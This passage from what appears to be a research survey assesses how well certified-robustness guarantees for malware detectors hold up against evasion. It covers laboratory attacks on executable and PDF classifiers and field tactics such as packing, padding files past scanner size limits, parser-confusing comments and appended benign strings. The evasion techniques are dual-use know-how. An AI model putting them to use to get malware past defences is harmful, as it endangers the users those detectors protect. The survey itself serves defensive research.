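| Huang and colleagues | about 500 (Sleipnir2) | Scores | 200 rounds, five runs | 99.2% |

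Attacks with longer searches succeed more often, but the studies also differed in MalConv's training data and in how much content they injected. Feedback may matter less than it appears from the table, because when Song and colleagues also tried GAMMA with access to scores, the success rates were similar or sometimes lower.

Gibert and colleagues' combined attack also suggests that the searches are incomplete. It reduced the ordinary MalConv's accuracy to 33.0%, but an attack that only enlarged the gaps between sections reduced it to 22.2%. More ways to edit a file should help an attacker, so the combined attack's search probably did not use them well.

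Small samples add uncertainty. An attack that fails on all 100 programs tested could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. In Saha and colleagues' tests, two programs make up 1% of the sample.

Certificates avoid these problems because they don't depend on anyone finding the best attack. As an example of what can happen without a certificate, He et al. describe recent adaptive attacks that broke the function-call features many leading defences relied on being robust.

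### When a few bytes are enough

Saha and colleagues found that editing a few dozen header bytes can help an attacker, whereas Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it gains almost nothing. An attacker with full knowledge of Saha and colleagues' ordinary MalConv could get 16.5% of programs past it by overwriting the 58 bytes in the DOS header, and 26.5% by changing header fields. For an attacker who could only query the model, the rates were 6% and 11%. A MalConv variant with non-negative weights in its last layer, which its designers intended as a defence, was much easier to evade. Both kinds of edit succeeded on 58.5% of programs with full knowledge and on about 55% with queries alone.

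RS-Del can certify most Sleipnir2 files against edits of this size, so a radius of about a hundred bytes has some practical value, though most attacks in the first table change far more bytes.

Signature rules can be equally sensitive. In the YARA test described earlier, 83% of the rule matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues counted these bytes but did not edit them, so the test does not show how many of the programs would still run if those bytes were changed. A file may also match several rules, in which case breaking one match would not prevent detection.

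Song and colleagues tested small edits on three commercial antivirus products. Their tool applies changes such as adding a section, renaming one or clearing the checksum until the detector no longer flags the file. It then removes every unnecessary change and tries to replace the rest with smaller ones, down to a single byte. In most cases, one or two changes were enough to evade detection.

A one-byte change got 33 of 1,000 malicious programs past the first product, 32 past the second and 3 past the third. Such a change defeats any signature that relies on a hash of the whole file, because the hash is a short fingerprint computed from all the file's bytes and any edit alters it. When larger changes were allowed, the tool got between 32% and 48% of the programs past each product.

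Song and colleagues found that changes of a few bytes did not fool the machine-learning models, but with no size limit the tool got 97.7% of programs past MalConv and 74.4% past EMBER. The edits that most reliably defeat learned detectors are thus mostly larger than RS-Del's radius. RS-Del's certificate would cover the one-byte edits, but only for its own verdict, not for that of a signature engine running in the same product.

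Results on one kind of detector are also poor predictors of results on the other. Over 80% of the files that evaded one learned model also evaded another, but fewer than 7% transferred between purely learned models and the commercial products.

### A collection of 77,943 modified programs

Attack research from 2026 still uses similar edits. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) uses Song and colleagues' tool to simulate an attacker who adapts to the detector. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) is about injecting imports, which are the names of system functions that a program declares it will use.

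*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes the largest recent collection, with 77,943 modified programs. They come from running five attack tools, including GAMMA and Song and colleagues' tool, on real malware and keeping at most one modified version of each program.

Of these, 72,450 pass the 2018 EMBER classifier, but this count overstates the edits' effect because EMBER had already missed about 34,800 of the originals. Among the 43,954 programs that EMBER originally caught, the tools got 41,680, or 95%, past it.

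Newer detectors were harder to fool. Attack tools aimed at EMBER2024 had a fairly low success rate. The detector also caught 97.6% of the original malware in the part of the collection sorted by family, compared with 42.1% for the older classifier. Most of the ten leading antivirus products tested resisted the modified files, but some other products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable.

#### File growth and edit distance

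The creators recorded how much each file grew, a rough measure of the size of the edits. When choosing among several modified versions of a file, they considered those more than 1.5 times the original length only if no shorter version passed EMBER, and they excluded anything over 25 MB. GAMMA tended to produce the largest files. In the part of the collection sorted by malware type, its files grew by more than 1,000% on average, similar to the eightfold addition in Huang and colleagues' test.

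With 512-byte chunks, Gibert and colleagues certify about 85% of files against a single insertion of half the file's original size, which makes the file 1.5 times as long. But growth can be much smaller than the edit distance, because several of the tools also overwrite headers, rearrange instructions or pack the program.

#### Whether the programs still work

The collection's creators did not test whether the modified programs still run. They relied on the tools' design to keep the programs working, but acknowledged that the tools sometimes produce faulty files. One tool, Pesidious, produced the same output for different programs 2,475 times and returned the original unchanged 502 times, so they replaced those files.

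Song and colleagues found that more than 60% of programs failed to run or behaved differently after a single edit by Gym-Malware, an older attack tool. They reduced the share to under 4% by rewriting most of the edits with a different software library and more safety checks. An evasion rate that counts broken programs overstates the threat, since a file that no longer runs does no harm.

The certificates cover both working and broken files, so they hold even if a modified program no longer runs. Broken files do affect comparisons between certified and observed results, because some of the successful evasions may be useless to an attacker. The original programs in the 2026 collection are also public, so researchers could measure the edit distance between each original and its modified version, run the modified version to check that it works, and see whether the original's certificate covers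 it.

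## Laboratory attacks on PDF detectors

Most of the attacks on executables add or overwrite bytes. Attackers can delete more freely from PDFs, and the best-known attack on PDF detectors takes advantage of this. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) presents EvadeML, a program that randomly edits a malicious PDF until it produces a version that the detector classifies as harmless and whose exploit still works.

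### How EvadeML searches

EvadeML starts with 48 copies of a malicious PDF. It parses each one into its object tree and edits each object with a probability of 10%, deleting it, replacing it or inserting another object after it. The new objects come from three harmless PDFs. The detector scores every copy, and a sandbox opens it in a virtual machine with an old version of Adobe Reader. A copy passes only if it makes the same network requests as the original. EvadeML keeps the copies with the best scores, replaces broken ones with working versions, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. It also saves sequences of edits that worked and tries them on later files. The attacker needs the detector's scores but not its internal details.

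Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious PDFs from Contagio. Only 1,414 showed network activity in the sandbox, and 1,384 remained after repackaging and removing duplicates. Hidost missed 882 of these before any attack. The final test set was the 500 files that both Hidost and PDFrate flagged.

EvadeML found a working evasive version of each of the 500 files for both detectors. On one desktop computer, the search took about six days against an open-source copy of PDFrate and two days against Hidost. Evans (2016) reports in the blog post *NDSS Talk* that EvadeML could still find evasive files after the researchers made PDFrate stricter by lowering its flagging threshold from 0.5 to 0.25.

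The number of edits used to evade detection varied widely. Against PDFrate, a single edit inserting pages from a harmless document worked on 162 files. Sequences of at most 45 edits worked on 400 files, while the last 100 needed between 48 and 354. Against Hidost, five single edits succeeded, including deleting the script's Length field, but each worked on only one or two files. A sequence of 61 edits worked on 334 files, and the longest sequence, with 85 edits, worked on 198.

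These sequences contain many unnecessary edits. Xu and colleagues point out that 23 well-chosen edits would have been as effective as the sequence of 85, because that sequence changed only 23 of Hidost's features.

### Counting the changed branches

The 162 files that evaded PDFrate after a single edit needed a subtree distance of only about one, because each edit was in one top-level branch. In one example, the PDF grew from 1 page to 68 and from 36,028 bytes to 503,739, so the added content was 13 times the original length. A majority vote over chunks could not guarantee detection after an addition of that size, but a proof about insertions in one branch could cover it.

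Evading Hidost usually involved more branches. Xu and colleagues list how often each feature changed in the 2,859 evasive files, which gives a minimum for each branch:

| Top-level branch | Files with added features (at least) | Files with deleted features (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 2,507 | 0 |
| PageLabels | 2,454 | 0 |
| ViewerPreferences | 2,363 | 0 |
| Pages | 1,991 | 54 |
| Names | 0 | 1,345 |
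| PageLayout | 40 | 865 |
| Threads | 825 | 0 |
| OpenAction | 718 | 330 |
| Outlines | 0 | 615 |
| AcroForm | 0 | 502 |

Taking the larger figure in each row gives an average of at least 4.9 changed branches per file. The 85-edit sequence changed features in eight branches, though not necessarily all eight in every file. The true numbers may be higher because Hidost ignores many possible paths.

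A typical evasive file is therefore well outside a certificate for one branch. Of the 2,859 files, 2,077 combine additions with deletions, so a proof that allows only one of the two could not cover them at any distance. But the search did not minimize the number of branches, and a more careful attacker might need fewer.

### Attacks on the certified networks

Chen and colleagues tested whether proving a detector robust to edits in one branch also makes larger edits that evade it harder to find. They improved EvadeML by choosing inserted objects that would change Hidost features and by keeping a more varied set of copies between generations, then ran it on 495 of the same malicious PDFs.

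The table compares the main network, trained to withstand insertions and deletions in one branch, with three alternatives. The retrained network was trained on altered PDFs but has no proof of robustness. The branch vote is the detector that deletes each branch in turn.

| Detector | False positive rate | Edits needed to evade on every file | Feature changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 2 | 133 |
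| Retrained network | 0.15% | 6 | 252 |
| Branch vote | 0.26% | 7 | 300 |
| Main certified network | 0.56% | 43 | 475 |

The search eventually evaded all four detectors on every file. But a single edit evaded the ordinary network on 99.6% of files, whereas 15 edits evaded the main network on only 63%. Training for certified robustness against small edits made larger attacks much harder to find. The comparison with the retrained network suggests that the proof-based training contributed to this, and not just the extra examples. Some of the difference may also arise because the main network flags files more often, since its false positive rate is almost four times the retrained network's.

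The number of feature changes can't be converted into a number of branches, because some branches contain far more features than others. If a file has both one-branch certificates, an evasive version must change at least two branches or mix insertions with other edits.

The extra effort also deters attackers less than one might expect from the number of edits. Evading each detector took between three days and two weeks on a desktop computer. Xu and colleagues found that one sequence of edits often works on hundreds of files, so an attacker could reuse the results of one search in many attacks.

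#### Attacks designed for the certificates

Chen and colleagues also designed attacks around the limits of their proofs. The "scatter" attack spreads insertions and deletions over different branches. Against the main network, it reduced the median number of edits from 11 to 8 but raised the median number of changed features from 228 to 289.

Another attack moves the exploit, for example from the action that runs when the document opens to one attached to a page. A single move got about 70% of files past a monotone classifier, whose malice score can fall when something is deleted. Chen and colleagues say moves do not work against the main network because its insertion and deletion properties cover them. But a move deletes from one branch and inserts into another, which the proofs do not strictly cover, so the network's resistance is an experimental result.

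Chen and colleagues combined both attacks against a second network, also trained to withstand insertions in all 42 branches. After three weeks, the search had evaded the network on 56% of files, using up to 14 edits. The network may not be robust on the remaining 44%, because the search had become stuck and they say their search method needs further improvement.

This second network has a certificate against unlimited insertions for 89% of the malicious test files. Unless the attacked files were very unusual, many of those that evaded it had that certificate. The certificate covers only insertions, and the attacker also deleted and moved objects.

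#### Evasive vectors and working files

Attacks that change only the feature vector produced very different results. A gradient search using full knowledge of the networks evaded the ordinary network on every file by changing at most 19 features, and the main network on about 93% of files. Chen and colleagues then converted 495 of the altered vectors into real PDFs and ran them in the sandbox. The changes had broken most of the exploits. Only about 1% of the PDFs both worked and evaded the ordinary network, and none both worked and evaded the main network.

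The second certified network did worse on this test, where 12% both worked and evaded detection. A search that ignores whether the exploit works can therefore give the wrong absolute risk and the wrong ranking of defences. EvadeML's sandbox check makes its results much stronger evidence about usable attacks, although the check covers only malware that makes network requests.

### Starting from a harmless document

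In a reverse mimicry attack, the attacker inserts malicious content into a harmless PDF. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) explains that the attack requires no particular knowledge of the detector. The attack can also avoid the original malware's certificate. The new file contains the harmless document's branches and only the exploit from the malicious one, so it may be far from the original malware, which is the file the certificate covers.

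Chen and colleagues made 250 working PDFs this way. The ordinary network, the branch vote and the main certified network flagged none of them. The second certified network flagged 50.8%, and a monotone classifier 48.8%.

Chen and colleagues take the 50.8% as a sign that robust training can generalise beyond the trained properties. Certificates against unlimited insertions could also explain the detections, and more directly. The new PDF can be viewed as a bare document containing only the exploit, to which the attacker has added everything in the harmless document. If the second network flags the bare document and has a certificate for it against unlimited insertions, it must also flag the combined PDF. The same reasoning applies to a monotone classifier. Chen and colleagues did not test the bare documents, so it is unclear how many of the detections this explains.

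They propose training insertion properties on harmless PDFs too. Such a property would have to be chosen carefully, because if it guaranteed that a harmless verdict survived any insertion in one branch, an attacker could insert an exploit there undetected.

### Confusing the parser

Subtree distance relies on the detector's parser building the same tree as the victim's PDF reader. Attackers can exploit differences between the parser and the reader. To measure such differences, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (*Extract Me If You Can*, 2016) modified Adobe Reader to record the JavaScript it ran when opening a file. They compared the results with those of several open-source tools on 163,306 PDFs from VirusTotal.

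On average, the tools missed the JavaScript in 22.47% of the malicious files whose JavaScript ran in the newer version of Adobe Reader. The tool libpdfjs found no JavaScript in 429 of 1,443 malicious files (about 30%), compared with 11 for jsunpack-n. Hidost uses the same PDF library as libpdfjs, Poppler, so it may have some of the same gaps.

The causes included programming errors, unsupported types of encryption and different ways of handling malformed files. For example, PDF files can contain comments, which the PDF standard requires software to ignore. Inserting the seven-character comment "%!@#!@#" into the trailer made one tool stop before it found any script, but Adobe Reader opened the file normally.

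Carmony and colleagues then combined several such tricks in a PDF with a working exploit. The file evaded every JavaScript extractor they tested, all the commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal, and PDFrate. They used only one exploit, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

A subtree certificate offers little protection against edits that mislead the detector's parser, because it starts from the tree that the parser produces. If an inserted comment makes the parser miss the OpenAction branch, the detector may classify a tree without the exploit, even though the attacker changed only a few bytes. A certificate based on raw bytes could cover the comment, but probably not the encryption or compression of whole objects.

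The published figures for the certified networks also leave out some files of this kind. Chen and colleagues' test set contained 3,448 malicious PDFs, but their verified results cover only the 3,416 they could parse. EvadeML likewise repackages every file in a standard form before the search begins, so its success does not depend on parser confusion.

One solution is to use the PDF reader's own parser. When Carmony and colleagues replaced the parser in an existing JavaScript detector with their modified Adobe Reader, the detector's detection rate rose from 68% to 96%. But the modified reader matches only one version of Adobe Reader, and adapting it to another takes a few hours of manual work. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead built a parser that repairs three common types of formatting error.

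### The test on Gmail

Xu and colleagues also tried their evasive PDFs on Gmail's malware scanner. Of the 500 files that evaded Hidost, 387 also evaded PDFrate, but only 3 evaded Gmail. After studying those three and doing some manual tests, the researchers found two much simpler edits: making any change to the JavaScript, such as declaring an extra variable, and padding the file. Evans reports that these worked for 47% of the malicious PDFs. The conference slides by Xu and colleagues give two successive results, 135 and then 179 out of 380.

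These edits differ greatly in size. An extra variable may need only a few characters if the script is not compressed, while Chen and colleagues cite a case in which padding a PDF to 7,050,000 bytes got it past the scanner. Both edits can leave all of Hidost's path features unchanged, so neither need affect the verdicts of Chen and colleagues' networks.

The test dates from 2016, so it provides little evidence about Gmail's scanner today. But it shows that edits tuned to one detector can be a poor guide to another's weaknesses. Gmail's scanner would have looked almost immune if judged only by the 3 successes in the first test.

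### Newer detectors without certificates

More recently, researchers have looked for features or models that are harder to evade. In *VAPD*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a PDF's features into 16 numbers and then reconstructs them. They train it only on harmless documents, so it should reconstruct malicious ones badly, and they treat a large error as a sign of malware. A second small network also scores the 16 numbers. VAPD uses the same 3,514 path features as Chen and colleagues' networks.

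Liu, Ming and colleagues tested VAPD and several other detectors with Chen and colleagues' adaptive version of EvadeML, and also carried out a reverse mimicry attack. The certified network in their comparison appears to be the one trained for unlimited insertions. All the models were trained on Contagio, and the table also gives their false positive rates on a newer collection. The certified network's rate there is calculated from its reported precision and recall.

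| Detector | False positives, Contagio | False positives, newer files | Malware still detected, adaptive EvadeML | Malware still detected, reverse mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | 0.04% | 13.1% | 0% | 14% |
| Hidost | 0.59% | 6.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified network | 1.89% | about 15% | 44% | 53% |
| VAPD | 0.85% | 2.9% | 94% | 89% |

The certified network's results under attack closely match those of Chen and colleagues. A more serious problem is that it flags about one in seven harmless newer files as malicious. A mail service could hardly use a detector with that false positive rate, although training on newer files might reduce it.

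VAPD did better than the certified network on every measure in the table, but it has no certificate. The adaptive attack was a better test of the certified network than of VAPD, because Chen and colleagues designed it to get around the certified network's properties. An attacker who designed a search around VAPD's reconstruction errors might succeed more than 6% of the time. A gradient attack with full knowledge of VAPD evaded it on about 90% of feature vectors, though many of those vectors may not correspond to working PDFs.

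Tests of VAPD's separate parts also show a trade-off between robustness and false positives. The autoencoder alone still detected 98.2% of files after the adaptive search and 100% after reverse mimicry, but its false positive rate was 8.19%. Adding the second network cut that rate to 0.85% but made the detector somewhat less robust. Attackers quickly evaded the second network when it was used alone.

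Another attack, MalGAN, gives a rough check on the certified network's proof. It uses a neural network to generate evasive feature vectors, and Chen and colleagues describe it as only inserting features. The property for unlimited insertions, which they verified for 89% of malicious files, therefore covers this attack. Liu, Ming and colleagues found that the certified network still detected 99.2% after the attack, which is consistent with the guarantee. VAPD detected 100%, but that result covers only the insertions MalGAN tried.

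Other researchers are changing the features that detectors use. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* describes a detector that translates each object into something like program instructions and analyses the links between objects. The paper reports 100% detection under the strongest attack tested that produces real PDFs, with a false positive rate of 0.07%. The detector's accuracy fell from 99.93% on the standard dataset to 96.62% on a larger one. The 2026 master's thesis *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* uses statistics computed from a PDF's raw and decoded content, because attackers can change keyword counts without affecting the exploit.

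## What malware seen in the field changes

Researchers who attack a detector in the laboratory have each program before and after the edit, so they can measure the distance between the two versions. Analysts who study malware in circulation usually have only the finished file. They can report that it is packed or carries hundreds of megabytes of zeros, but without the original they can only estimate the size of the change. Their samples also depend on how they collect files. VirusTotal receives whatever its users submit, a security company sees what reaches its customers, and some reports describe a single infection.

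### How common packing is

Demetrio and colleagues excluded packing from their attacks because it creates a new program, and they wanted to show that much smaller changes are enough. Criminals have no reason to limit themselves to small changes. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, examined files that a security company had analysed for customers around the world between 2015 and 2018. About 75% of the malicious files were packed. Up to half of the harmless files were packed too, because software companies use packing to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse.

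Later collections give much lower figures. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) found known packers or similar protection tools on 22% of their malicious programs. In Joyce and colleagues' EMBER2024 collection, about 6% of malicious files have a tag naming a packer. Packing seems to be rare on Apple computers, where *MALET & Katalina* (2026) found it in 610 samples.

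| Collection | Malicious files with packing | What the figure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues: one company's customers, 2015–2018 | 75% | Packers that hide from the company's tools |
| Dambra and colleagues: 67,000 Windows programs from VirusTotal, 2021–2022 | 22% | Custom packers, 64-bit programs, installers |
| Joyce and colleagues: 1.6 million files in six formats from VirusTotal, 2023–2024 | about 6% | Packers that antivirus products don't name, files over 100 MB |
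| *MALET & Katalina*: macOS malware | 1.36% | Packers without a known signature |

Most of the difference probably comes from how each group looked for packing. The company that supplied the 75% figure ran each program and watched for code it wrote into memory and then executed, which can reveal previously unseen packers. Signature tools recognise only packers whose signatures they contain. *MALET & Katalina* and Dambra and colleagues relied on static checks of this kind, and EMBER2024's tags come from the names antivirus products give to files. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes a test in which small changes to a packer made a signature detector miss it every time.

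Even running programs can fail to reveal that they are packed. In a separate set, Aghakhani and colleagues combined signature tools with two systems that run the programs, and still classified 5,752 malicious programs as unpacked. They checked 20 of these by hand and found unpacking code in 18.

Dambra and colleagues also took 100 programs from each of 670 malware families, so a rare family counts as much as a common one. In some families 99% of the programs were packed, and in others none were. Of the four figures, 75% is therefore the best guide to Windows malware, though it is the oldest.

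Attackers can use someone else's packer instead of writing their own. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* names two services, HeartCrypt and BatCloak, that pack programs on demand through a website. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studies an underground forum's trade in crypters, which are packers built specifically to evade antivirus products.

### A packed copy in bytes and chunks

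Packing changes nearly every byte it compresses or encrypts. If a packer compresses the 256,000-byte program from the earlier examples to 100,000 bytes, including the routine that restores it, the edit distance is at least 156,000, because each deletion removes only one byte. This is over 1,000 times RS-Del's ceiling of 138 bytes at its best setting.

If the packer encrypts the program without compressing it, the length stays about the same but the edit distance is even larger. Encrypted bytes look random, so only about one in 256 matches the original byte at the same position. Shifting the two files against each other can line up more matches, but by a counting argument the longest common subsequence is at most about 17% of the length, so the edit distance is at least about 212,000.

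A vote among 500 chunks can't certify against full encryption either, because its certificate holds for changes to up to 250 chunks and such encryption changes practically all of them. The change in the file-size feature alone also puts most packed copies outside the radius of 0.3 that Giri and colleagues calculate for EMBER vectors.

A chunk certificate can cover some partially packed programs, as long as more than half of the file survives unchanged and in alignment. For example, a packer might encrypt only a 60,000-byte code section, leave everything else in place and append a 4,096-byte restoring routine. The encrypted section touches at most 119 chunks, the altered headers perhaps two more, and the routine adds eight. If all 500 original chunks voted malicious before packing, the vote afterward is at worst 379 malicious to 129 benign, and the detector still flags the file.

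Repacking a program with a new encryption key produces an unrelated sequence of bytes, so a certificate for one packed copy won't cover the next. Aghakhani and colleagues note that some of the 680,000 new files VirusTotal was analysing each day were repacked versions of known malware.

### What packing does to a static classifier

A detector may still flag a packed copy that no certificate covers. To see when this happens, Aghakhani and colleagues packed as many of 50,724 programs as they could with nine commercial and free packers, then trained classifiers on different mixtures of programs.

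A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs, because it had partly learned to detect packing. When the malicious and harmless programs used different packers, the classifier learned which packers the malware used. When both groups used the same packers in similar proportions, it told them apart with fairly few errors. Most packers leave some traces of the original program, such as file headers in the resources section.

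Those traces didn't help much with unfamiliar packers. Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer at a time out of the training data, then tested the classifier on files packed with it. The false positive rate was 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. A classifier trained on all nine packers missed 42% of the packed malware collected in the field.

They also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program and attaches it to a file that is otherwise the same for every program. The classifier could not distinguish packed malicious programs from packed harmless ones, even after training on files from the same packer. This limits what a static certificate can guarantee, because a detector certified to flag every such packed copy of a malicious program would also have to flag harmless programs packed the same way.

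Across 670 families, Dambra and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.015) between the share of packed programs in a family and how accurately a static classifier recognised that family as malicious. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but they trained and tested on the same families, so the classifier had usually seen the packer before. Their result fits Aghakhani and colleagues' finding that familiar packers do limited harm to detection. Dambra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the families hardest to recognise may use custom packers that their tools missed.

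The classifier seems to use different evidence for packed programs. Sequences of machine instructions accounted for 23% of feature importance on unpacked programs and 8% on packed ones, while raw byte sequences rose from 49% to 62%. Those byte sequences can act like a signature for a packed family, which would help detection until the family changes its packer.

Common packers can even make a file look more suspicious. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 ordinary Windows programs with Themida, a commercial product, and submitted them to VirusTotal. At least five of the six VirusTotal engines that relied on machine learning and static features flagged 553 of the programs. An attacker gains little from a packer that detectors already treat as a sign of malware. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) describes the same bias in more recent work, where packed files are still much more common among malicious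 training samples than among harmless ones.

### Files inflated to hundreds of megabytes

Padding is a much simpler change. The attacker adds a long run of meaningless bytes, usually zeros, so that the file exceeds the size limit of a scanner or sandbox. Zeros compress to almost nothing, so the victim downloads a small archive.

Emotet, a malware network that spreads by email, padded its files when it resumed its campaigns in March 2023. Trend Micro's *Emotet returns now adopts binary padding for evasion* describes a program file padded from 616 KB to 548.1 MB. The Word documents that downloaded it were also padded. According to Cisco Talos' *Emotet switches to OneNote*, one document of about 500 MB arrived in an archive of about 646 KB, and some documents also contained passages from *Moby Dick* as filler.

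Newer campaigns use the same method. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied 43 files from an April 2026 campaign that spread the password stealer Vidar. Of these, 29 belonged to groups whose files had zeros added at the end. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Lumma Stealer infection with Sectop RAT (ArechClient2)* gives exact sizes for another password stealer, downloaded from a site advertising pirated software.

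| Program | Size without most of the padding | Size with padding | Added bytes as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2023 | 616 KB | 548.1 MB | about 890 |
| Vidar loader, 2026 | 2.3 MB | 491 MB | about 210 |
| Lumma Stealer, 2026 | 7.1 MB | 806 MB | about 110 |

These are individual files that analysts chose to describe, so they show how large the padding can be but not how common it is. Krejsa's *GoFlateLoader* gives a better idea of scale for one campaign. The loader it describes, a program that decodes and runs other malware, typically measures 700 to 950 MB. The security company Gen protected more than 33,000 of its users from it after the start of April 2026. That count excludes users of other products and any copies that Gen's products missed. Trellix, another security company, saw a spike in emails with compressed, oversized files in 2023, including inflated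 Windows programs every month.

The collections researchers use to train and test detectors contain few files of this kind. VirusTotal rejects uploads over 650 MB, which Krejsa believes is why GoFlateLoader's files are usually just above that size. EMBER2024 excludes files over 100 MB, and Gibert and colleagues tested only files up to 1 MB.

#### A 500 MB pad on a 256,000-byte program

If an attacker appends 500 MB of zeros to the 256,000-byte program, the padding is nearly 2,000 times as long as the program. In edit distance, it counts as 500 million insertions, about 3.6 million times RS-Del's ceiling of 138.

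With 512-byte chunks, the pad adds about 976,600 chunks to the original 500. Even if the detector classifies every original chunk as malicious, those chunks supply only 0.05% of the votes. To catch the file, the flagging threshold would have to be low enough to flag any file in which one chunk in 2,000 looked malicious, and a detector that strict would flag a great many harmless programs.

These calculations assume the worst about how the model classifies the added bytes. In practice, zeros may have no effect. DRSM brings every file to 2 MB before it votes, so the original program and the padded copy become the same input and get the same verdict. This protection comes from how DRSM prepares its input, and the program is too short for DRSM's eight-chunk version to certify. The protection wouldn't extend to random padding, which Krejsa saw in some GoFlateLoader files, because random bytes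 would fill the empty chunks and could give them votes.

The larger difficulty is that a product may never run its detector on the file. Unit 42 reports that most automated sandboxes silently skip files above a limit of 50 to 100 MB. Static scanners often have size limits too. A certificate only guarantees what the detector's verdict would be, so it doesn't help if the detector never runs.

Raising the size limit would make some certified detectors slow. RS-Del's unoptimised code would take over an hour to produce 1,000 thinned copies of a 500 MB file. Unit 42 instead recommends removing the zeros before applying the limit, since the largest Vidar loader compresses to about 2.4 MB.

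Nine days after its return, Emotet switched from the padded Word documents to OneNote files. No certificate for executables or PDFs covers a change of document format, and such a change cannot be expressed as a radius.

### Video game text against a deployed product

Attackers in these campaigns used padding to exploit size limits. In 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that added content could also defeat the learned model in a commercial product, CylancePROTECT. They appended text strings from a video game to known malware, and the model treated those strings as strong evidence that the file was harmless.

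SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* reports that, with the bypass, Cylance's product missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs, including all of the ten most prominent in May 2019. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports a success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. It judged that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method, because it requires no changes to the malware itself.

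Neither account gives the length of the added text. For the 256,000-byte program, RS-Del could cover at most 138 bytes, or roughly two lines. The vote among 500 chunks could cover an appended block of about 250 KB, probably more than enough for a list of strings. Cylance's product had neither kind of certificate, but chunk certificates seem best suited to this sort of edit.

The demonstration resembles GAMMA and other laboratory attacks, and it also came from researchers. Some evidence suggests that criminals add content for a similar purpose. Aghakhani and colleagues mention that the Zeus malware family inserts selected bytes to keep the file's randomness low, because many tools treat high randomness as a sign of packing. They don't say how many bytes Zeus inserts.

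### New builds and new languages

Malware authors can also change a program by recompiling it. The service that produced the Vidar loaders generates a unique file each time, and Unit 42 found 27 different build identifiers among the 43 samples. The loaders import functions from only one Windows library and have meaningless codes in place of their data type names. GoFlateLoader includes decoy code that varies between builds.

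Neither report compares builds byte by byte, so the distances could vary widely. If only a build identifier of a few dozen characters changed, the new file might be within RS-Del's radius, and the change would affect only one or two chunks. Decoy code has a much larger effect because adding a few instructions near the start moves the later functions, which changes the distances stored in many of the instructions that call them. If 200 calls each change by at least one byte, the edit distance exceeds 138 before counting the decoy code. If those calls are spread over more than half of the chunks, the chunk certificate fails as well.

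Rewriting a program in another language changes it even more. Ontinue's *Vidar Malware* describes Vidar 2.0 as a complete rewrite from C++ to C. The analysed sample has about 342 KB of code, declares no imported functions and uses a technique that breaks up the normal order of each function. Because both the source code and the compiler are different, few long stretches of bytes will match the old version. The distance between the two versions is therefore likely to be a large fraction of the file, far outside what the byte and chunk certificates cover. An import count that falls to zero would also move an EMBER vector by much more than 0.3.

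The same calculation applies whether a person or a language model does the rewriting, because the certificates depend only on the resulting files. A language model could make such rewrites easier and more frequent, but it could also make small changes that a certificate covers, such as renaming a few strings. Analysts would therefore have to compare the old and new files to tell whether a certificate applies, rather than rely on how the new version was written.

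### PDFs with a link and no exploit

Chen and colleagues trained their certified PDF networks on the Contagio dataset, where the typical attack is a script that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader. Many malicious PDFs today contain only a link or a QR code that takes the victim to a fake login page or a download, so a detector has no malicious script to find.

EMBER2024 gives a rough idea of how uncommon known exploits have become in malicious PDFs. It has about 32,800 malicious PDFs, but only 2,991 files across its six formats have a tag naming an exploited vulnerability. Even if all of those were PDFs, over 90% of the malicious PDFs would have no such tag. The tags depend on antivirus products naming the vulnerability, so some untagged PDFs could contain an exploit.

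Link-based PDFs are a problem for the certificates because the harmful part can be very small. An attacker can take a real invoice and replace the payment link with the address of a fake site. Both versions have the same Hidost features, so the detector must classify them the same way and will be wrong about one of them. A QR code causes the same problem, since the feature vector records that an image is present but not what it shows.

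A certificate on raw bytes could make matters worse. Replacing a 40-character address takes about 40 edits if the address isn't compressed, well within a radius of 138. A detector that certified the real invoice as harmless at that radius would therefore be guaranteed to pass the fraudulent version too. A useful detector for these documents has to be sensitive to a small change in the link's address, and would probably need information about where the link leads.

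### How detectors fare on evasive files

Joyce and colleagues built a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. When VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. The set leaves out malware that stayed undetected and files that nobody submitted. It also can't show which edits made the files hard to detect, because it doesn't pair the files with earlier versions.

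The collection's standard classifier, a set of decision trees without a certificate, did much worse on these files. Given a random malicious file and a random harmless one, it scored the harmless file as more malicious 0.3% of the time on the ordinary test set and 4.6% of the time on the challenge set. For a classifier trained only on PDFs, the figure rose from 0.9% to 9.3%.

Joyce and colleagues emphasise another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which fell from 0.997 to 0.572. This exaggerates the difference, because the measure falls when malicious files are rarer, even if the classifier recognises them equally well. Half of the files in the ordinary test are malicious, compared with about 2% in the challenge test.

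On the same measure, the classifier scored 0.899 for 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data, although malicious files made up less than 1% of that test. The challenge files were therefore harder to detect than files from new families, partly because the challenge set included only files that had already evaded about 70 products.

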